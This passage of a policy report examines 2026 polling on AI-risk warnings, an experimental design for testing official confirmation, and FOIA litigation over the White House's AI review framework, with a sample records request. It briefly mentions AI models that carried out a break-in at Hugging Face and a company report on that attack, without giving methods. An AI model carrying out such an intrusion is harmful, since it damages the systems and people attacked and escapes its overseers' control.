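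There is some evidence that public opinion had changed by September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing concern, based on a poll taken between September 18 and 21. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust these executives have an extra reason to worry about what they are building.

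Comparing different pollsters' questions can suggest changes in opinion that never happened. In February, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) reported 71% on a similar question in May. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 64% from a poll that began the day after Altman and Amodei spoke at the United Nations in September. That poll was by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Differences in wording are a likelier explanation for the rise and fall than Anthropic's April announcement frightening people and the September speeches calming them. Pew, for example, recorded 16% as "not sure".

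### Why timing is weak evidence

Some news reports treated September's polls as evidence that the warnings had persuaded the public. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll to show that most Americans believed what AI leaders were telling them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) more cautiously described its figures as coming "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". A single poll can't show whether opinion changed or why.

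Even a change between two polls can be misleading evidence of an announcement's effect. In April 2025, 44% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That share rose by 11 points over the following year, all before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If Anthropic had announced the model in January 2026 instead, the same two polls would have looked like strong evidence that the announcement had frightened people.

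An older example shows the opposite pattern, with less concern after a warning than before it. In April 2023, a YouGov (2023) survey of more than 20,000 people found that 46% of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race. The next month, leading scientists and AI executives signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. By late 2024, the figure was 36% in a smaller survey described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* The timing alone doesn't show that the statement reassured people.

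Other developments in 2026 could have made people more worried. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%, according to Gallup (2026). The Hugging Face break-in could have worried people by itself, apart from the warnings about it. The causation could also run the other way, with executives issuing warnings because the public is already anxious.

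Amodei has denied that the executives' warnings are the main reason people dislike AI. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he blamed "a crisis of trust" in companies and governments that goes back decades. He has an interest in this explanation because critics in his own industry blame him for the hostility, but the low trust in Quinnipiac's survey is consistent with it.

Averages can also hide differences between groups in how messages affect them. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This fits Engagious' focus groups, where the executives' warnings persuaded only liberals. But liberals may instead have become more worried only because a president they opposed was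 promoting AI.

### Investors, banks and legislators

A message can achieve its purpose without persuading the public. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to call for more research instead of disputing findings about smoking, and argues that the AI industry protects itself by flooding the debate with possible future risks. If the purpose was to make voters less keen on regulation, it has failed. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The strategy could still have succeeded with the much smaller number of people who write laws or provide money.

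Investors are an obvious audience for these warnings. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described them as "part fundraising" in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before, at a valuation of $380 billion. But the same event can attract investors and cause alarm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds to the claim that talk of extinction brought money into AI with a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed investors and also made people worry about where the technology was heading. Mythos may have done the same in 2026.

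Share prices make investors' reactions easier to date than voters'. Economists compare a share's movement on the day of an announcement with what the rest of the market would lead them to expect. With invented figures, suppose that a security company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day of a warning, the market falls by 1% and the shares fall by 6%. The unexplained part is

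−6% − (1.2 × −1%) = −4.8%

This would be good evidence that investors learned something that day, but it would not show whether they reacted to the danger or the model's abilities, because a launch announcement covers both. The method also would not have worked for Anthropic in April, since its shares were not publicly traded.

Banks' actions are easy to observe, but they don't necessarily show what bank managers think of the danger. Some banks were testing Mythos soon after the Treasury meeting, perhaps because their regulators had suggested it.

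*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that researchers have surveyed political leaders about AI less often than the public. But legislators and officials leave documents, such as the testimony on Chinese distillation that cited OpenAI's letter. These records show that information passed from a company to officials, but not that it changed anyone's mind, because a legislator who already wanted sanctions would have welcomed the same evidence.

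### How to test official confirmation

An experiment could measure how much more people believe a company's warning when officials appear to confirm it. Everyone would read the same warning about the same fictional model, and researchers would randomly assign what each person read next.

| Version | What follows the company's warning |
|---|---|
| Company alone | An unrelated paragraph of the same length |
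| Officials react | News that senior officials have called in bank chiefs to discuss the model |
| Officials react, source disclosed | The same news, plus a sentence explaining that the officials relied on the company's briefing |
| Officials tested it | The same news, plus a sentence explaining that government scientists tested the model and agreed with the company |

Participants would then estimate how dangerous the model was. The effect of confirmation would be any increase in the estimates of those who read about the officials' reaction over those who read the company's warning alone. If readers treat the company's claim as a single piece of evidence, disclosing that the officials relied on the company should remove most of that effect. If the disclosure removes almost none of it, readers are counting the same claim twice. Comparing the last two versions would show how much weight readers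 give to an independent test.

The effects might be small, so the experiment would need a lot of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two versions, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people per version, or roughly 6,300 in all. That is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three studies. Researchers should also question the participants again some weeks later, since people may remember that officials were alarmed and forget where the officials got their information.

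Such an experiment could not show what Americans thought in April 2026. A pollster that was interviewing people the week Kevin Hassett confirmed the bank meeting on television could compare answers given just before and just after he did. The gap of a day or two would rule out slow trends as the explanation for any difference. But Anthropic had announced the model only three days before he spoke, so some of the later respondents would also have had more time to hear about the announcement.

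## Which records would reveal coordination

An experiment can measure whether people believe a warning, but finding out whether a company and a government agreed on it requires reading their records. In the United States, the usual way to get them is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. In August 2026, Protect Democracy used it to request the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models, but the group had received no pages by early November.

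### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On August 7 Protect Democracy sent much the same request to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six kinds of record. Three cover the framework's text, its legal authority, and the companies taking part or invited to take part. The other three cover the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, which the White House announced in July as a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws.

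The group asked the agencies to expedite its request because new models were going through the review every few weeks. ONCD said it needed more than 20 days, citing limited resources. The science office wanted the request delivered another way, and the other two agencies missed the deadline for deciding whether to expedite it. The group sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes an unnamed White House official who told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone".

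On September 15 the two sides told the court that they had narrowed the request to four categories. Protect Democracy still asked for the framework's text and the legal authority for both programmes. It now asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms only as officials had given them to AI companies, and for documents identifying the trusted partners. It dropped its request for the names of the developers taking part.

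ONCD replied for all four agencies on October 30. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

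The reply took 84 days, which is quick by current standards. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, and many reporters now file FOIA requests only for book projects.

With its letter, ONCD sent a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the legal reason for withholding it.

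| Record | Date (2026) | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

### The four exemptions

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. ONCD wrote that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". That is hard to reconcile with the official's implication in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or the government may have classified the text later. Under the 2009 order on classification, an agency can classify a record after someone has requested it, but only record by record and with a senior official's involvement. Protect Democracy had said that it did not want the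 classified tests and thresholds the framework refers to.

Exemption 3 applies when another law forbids disclosure. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with it. That protection readily covers a report of a software flaw, but it is less clear how it covers the government's own procedure for reviewing models.

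Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. ONCD said it drew the trusted partners from customer lists that companies had given it in confidence, so Exemption 4 is probably its best claim. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information can be confidential if its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government with an assurance of privacy. The owner does not have to prove that disclosure would do serious commercial harm.

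Exemption 5 lets the government withhold internal papers, including legal advice, communications with the president and discussion before a decision. The draft order fits this exemption well because officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it contains discussion between ONCD and the Justice Department's legal advisers.

The framework fits much less well, because officials had finished it and shown it to companies. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and submitted edits in late July. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat papers that Native American tribes had exchanged with the department as internal, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in a dispute over water. AI companies commenting on rules for their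 own products are in a similar position.

An agency must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. ONCD said there was nothing to separate, which is a strong claim about a seven-page procedure that officials had reviewed with a group of companies. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims as of November 6.

### What the index gives away

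A list of withheld records is still evidence. The 28 withheld messages went from the government to AI companies and identified partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25, the day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and Lutnick's letter allowing selected organisations to use Mythos 5. The last is dated September 17, eleven weeks after the government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. So officials were still telling developers which partners had clearance even though no export licence required it.

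In July a White House official had said that companies needed no permission to release a model. The messages don't quite contradict this, since a developer could have volunteered for the process and then followed its rules. But they fit OpenAI's private account, that the government approved access customer by customer, better than its public account, that the company had only shared a list.

The index also has informative gaps. It lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, so either officials never gave companies written terms or the search missed them. The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal authority behind both programmes, and that order predates them. Government lawyers may have written a later analysis that the search did not find, or the government may have launched the programmes without one.

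### What full disclosure would leave unknown

If a judge ordered the release of all 60 pages, outsiders would learn the rules, the trusted partners and something about the legal reasoning. They might still not learn whether anyone had agreed on a message, because none of the requested categories covers talking points, draft announcements or messages about publicity. The 28 messages might show who could use GPT-5.6 in June but not whether OpenAI and the White House had settled on how to describe the arrangement. The request also excludes the edits that three companies reportedly made to the framework, since it asked for the finished text.

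Protect Democracy wanted the rules, and its questions suited that purpose. Most of the other pressure on the White House has had the same aim. Twenty-eight organisations signed a September 9 letter to Trump that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) organised with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group. They accepted that the government might have "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions", but wanted it to release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

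They also argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

Senator Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to six senior officials on August 3 to ask for details of the government's recent interventions (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). They complained that the Commerce Department and Anthropic had settled the June restrictions "outside of public view". In October, two Democratic senators asked about industry influence on the White House's AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). An honest answer could reveal the companies' edits to the framework.

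Congress can sometimes get records that FOIA requesters cannot, because the FOIA exemptions do not entitle an agency to withhold information from Congress. Individual senators can only request records, while a committee can subpoena them, and the majority party usually controls that decision.

### An agreement both sides signed

Companies and the government have produced at least one public text together. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump, who called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards.

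"Project optimism" is Basu's summary, and none of the wording he quotes from the accord is an instruction about how companies should speak. A promise to project optimism would be remarkable, because the companies had spent the month warning about catastrophe. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, reported the day before the signing, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The signatories also described the accord differently afterwards. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

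The accord therefore shows that the two sides agreed on one public document, but not that they agreed on what to say about AI risk afterward. The drafts would be much more useful. If an early version contained a warning about losing control of AI and a later one did not, the margin comments might show who removed it and what they got in return.

### What each kind of record would show

Most of what outsiders can already read is weaker evidence of message coordination than a jointly edited draft.

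| Record | What it would show | What it would miss | Public now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendars and meeting logs | Who met, and when | What they said | Some, such as the Federal Reserve chair's calendar |
| Draft statements with both sides' edits | Who proposed which words, and who accepted them | Anything the two sides settled by phone | No, apart from the finished accord |
| Embargo terms and launch schedules | An agreed hour or order of announcements | Whether anyone discussed the wording | No |
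| A developer's comments on a test report | Whether the tester softened a finding after hearing from the developer | Findings the tester softened without being asked | Rarely, though METR says when a developer has redacted its work |
| Contracts and testing agreements | Who has the right to approve or delay publication | How the two sides use those rights in practice | Britain's memoranda are, but CAISI has only announced its agreements |
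| US lobbying filings | Spending, and the bills and subjects discussed | The arguments, and the officials who heard them | Yes, every quarter |
| UK ministers' meeting lists | The minister, the company, the date and a short purpose | Most civil servants' meetings, and the substance of any meeting | Yes, after a delay |

The British lists are useful mainly for building a timeline. If a minister met a developer two days before they both praised a new testing agreement, a researcher would know which week's emails to request.

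A contract can make a developer's influence over an evaluator's report look larger or smaller than it was. The developer may never use its right of approval, and an evaluator whose contract gives it complete freedom may still show the developer every draft out of courtesy. An investigator would have to compare the first draft of the report with the published version to tell these cases apart.

FOIA covers only the government's copies of such records. A company's internal messages usually become public through a leak, a subpoena or a lawsuit, as Amodei's emails with the Pentagon did.

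### What California and the European Union make companies publish

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising those assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They can redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as that is safe. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could still find it some years later.

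SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with penalties for large developers of up to $1 million per violation. The ban would apply to a false statement even if officials had approved it. But it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few specified ways. The ban therefore probably wouldn't cover a company that exaggerated an ordinary hacking risk.

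Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators receive more information than the public does. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice promised to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each such model. They must publish a summary of that report only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and officials must protect confidential business information.

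Both laws make it easier to catch a misleading account of risk, because a reader can compare a press release with a report that the company was legally required to write. But neither law requires a company to disclose that it showed a government its announcement in advance, or that officials asked for a change.

On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits of advanced models. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

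Trade negotiators could also limit what future laws can require AI companies to disclose. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren accused AI companies of lobbying to use the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada to weaken regulators' access to information about their models, according to Reuters' *Warren accuses AI firms of trying to curb oversight in trade accord* (2026).

### Logging contacts between officials and companies

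A more direct remedy would be to make someone write down each contact. Governments already do this in several fields:

- Anyone who lobbies the US Federal Communications Commission in person on most rulemaking matters must file a summary in the public record, normally within two business days.
- People who represent foreign governments in the United States must report their contacts with officials and file copies of the material they distribute to influence opinion.
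- Since January 2025 the European Commission's managers have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists, along with minutes.

Civil liberties groups have proposed something similar for social media. The free speech organisation FIRE drafted a model bill that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with platforms about users' posts. FIRE was responding to the kind of informal pressure at issue in *Murthy*, where the plaintiffs needed court orders to find out what officials had written.

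Besides names and dates, a useful log for AI models could record which model was involved and include a yes-or-no field for whether anyone discussed what either side would say in public. If so, the official would attach the draft or describe the request. Officials could publish the entry 90 days after the model's release, when the launch plan would no longer be secret.

A log would have cleared up some of the uncertainty about April 2026 by showing whether Anthropic knew in advance about the Treasury's meeting with the bank chiefs, and whether anyone at the Treasury had seen the Mythos Preview announcement before it came out.

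A log's weakness is that the officials being monitored fill it in, so one who wanted to hide an agreement could tick "no". But a false entry is riskier than no entry, because an email that later contradicted it would embarrass both sides. The communications commission's rule also makes the lobbyist responsible for filing. If companies and officials both had to report AI contacts, comparing their reports would reveal any contact that only one side had reported.

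### A request aimed at messaging

Anyone can ask about messaging under existing law. The sample request below covers the month in which the government restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6. A researcher could send it to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department.

> Under the Freedom of Information Act, please send the following records, dated June 9 to July 10, 2026, that concern Fable 5, Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6: (1) drafts of press releases, blog posts, social media posts, interview answers or talking points that your staff exchanged with Anthropic, OpenAI or anyone acting for them, including comments, tracked changes and covering messages; (2) messages with those companies about an embargo, the date or hour of an announcement, or who would speak first; (3) messages in which either side asked the other to add, remove, soften,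 delay or confirm a public statement about a model's risks, and any replies; (4) the companies' comments on draft government test reports, and your staff's comments on draft system cards; and (5) notes, calendar entries and call logs for conversations about these subjects. Please search the email, text messages and messaging apps of the agency head, the chief of staff, and staff who handle public affairs or industry relations. Please look for "@anthropic.com" or "@openai.com" together with "embargo", "talking points", "statement", "announcement", "rollout" or "blog". Please include any prompt in which staff gave one of these drafts to an AI system. This request does not seek classified test results, details of unpatched flaws, methods of bypassing safeguards, or customer lists. Please remove such material, release the rest, and provide an index of anything you withhold.

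The first four items ask only for records exchanged between officials and companies. After *Klamath*, the government would have trouble calling those records internal, so Exemption 5 should be less of an obstacle than it was for the draft order. Exemption 4 should matter less too, because a launch date is no longer confidential after the launch and press releases are meant to be published. The last paragraph excludes the material that is easiest to justify withholding.

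The sample leaves out the talking points that officials wrote for one another. Those would be interesting, but Exemption 5 protects them much more strongly than the records in the sample. A dispute over them could delay the release of the other records, so they belong in a separate request.

Requesters already search by email domain. In December 2025 America First Legal, a conservative group, asked ONCD for its communications with a list of organisations that study or campaign against disinformation, and gave each organisation's email domain. Its request, which America First Legal (2026) later filed in court, also asked for records about the "suppression of narratives". That wording is riskier because a records officer can search for an embargo, but has to interpret an email to decide whether it suppresses a narrative. ONCD refused to speed up the request, and the group sued in February.

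A records request also needs the right names for offices and subjects. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *Freedom of Information Act* page, archived from the previous administration, lists offices of public affairs and of stakeholder engagement. These two are the most likely to hold draft statements, though the structure may have changed since. On September 29 Trump ordered agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so a request about later events should include both terms. CAISI is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

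### Records that a request cannot reach

Some of the most important people in the 2026 contacts are outside FOIA. The law does not cover the president's immediate staff or the vice president's office, so a requester cannot use it to get notes from Susie Wiles or JD Vance. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *FOIA and Legal* page says that ONCD does not handle requests for the White House Office. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally cannot request White House records until five years after a president leaves office, which means 2034 for Trump's current term. If Wiles emailed the Treasury about Anthropic, though, a requester may be able to get the Treasury's copy.

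It therefore matters which office does the work. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, November 2026), an Associated Press story based on unnamed sources, reported that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's records at the Commerce Department remain subject to FOIA. But if staff start sending draft findings to the president's immediate staff and getting instructions by phone, the department's files will record less of what happened.

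The White House also has a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Clayton's agency accepts FOIA requests, so it would be worth requesting its records too, although an intelligence agency can argue more easily than most agencies that its records are secret.

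### What disclosure would cost

Publishing records about messaging would seldom endanger security, because press lines are written for the public. Earlier drafts may contain sensitive details, such as the name of a product with an unpatched flaw, but officials can black those out. Protect Democracy's complaint draws a related comparison with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report on its models' break-in at Hugging Face about six weeks after the incident. Outside evaluators published their own analysis the same day. If a company can publicly explain how its models carried out an attack, a government can probably disclose who edited a press release.

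The harm to candid advice is more serious. Officials need to be able to suggest a bad idea and have a colleague reject it, and they will write less freely if they expect their emails to be published. This is a good argument for protecting discussion inside government, but it applies less to a company negotiating over its own reputation.

Some exchanges with companies improve what the public hears, though. An official may send a paragraph to the developer to check, and so avoid exaggerating a model's abilities. If officials stop doing this because the email would look like collusion, their statements will contain more mistakes. Including the draft in a log could reduce that problem, because readers could see whether the company had corrected a figure or softened a warning.

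Protecting trade secrets is more a reason to delay releasing records than to withhold them permanently. A competitor could benefit from knowing the date of a launch and the list of new abilities beforehand, but both are public afterwards. Some information stays valuable for longer, including customer lists and the reasons a company's research is speeding up, but a request about public statements rarely has to cover either.

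Disclosure could also push these conversations off the record. Officials have done this with far more serious matters. In March 2025, the editor of The Atlantic was accidentally included in a Signal group where senior Trump administration officials were discussing strikes on Yemen, with some messages set to disappear. Federal law lets officials use a private account for government business only if they copy the message to an official account or forward it within 20 days. That rule is hard to enforce when someone deletes the message, and it doesn't cover unrecorded phone calls.

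AI tools create another gap in the records. If an official pastes a company's email into a chatbot and asks for a statement, the prompt would be clear evidence of where the wording came from, but only if the agency keeps it. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026) warn in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies escape oversight of their decisions when they don't create records of their dealings with AI.

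This could destroy a lot of evidence. In the earlier invented example, an empty search lowered the estimate of an agreement from 30% to about 18%, because a search had a 50% chance of finding a jointly edited statement if the two sides had agreed. Now suppose that officials, expecting requests, settle most of these matters by phone, so that the chance falls to 10%. After an empty search the estimate becomes

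(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.99) ≈ 28%

The search would then be almost worthless as evidence that no agreement existed, and an honest government would find it harder to clear itself. A rule requiring officials to log calls as well as emails would help, especially if the companies had to file their own entries, because both sides would then have to break the law to keep a conversation secret.
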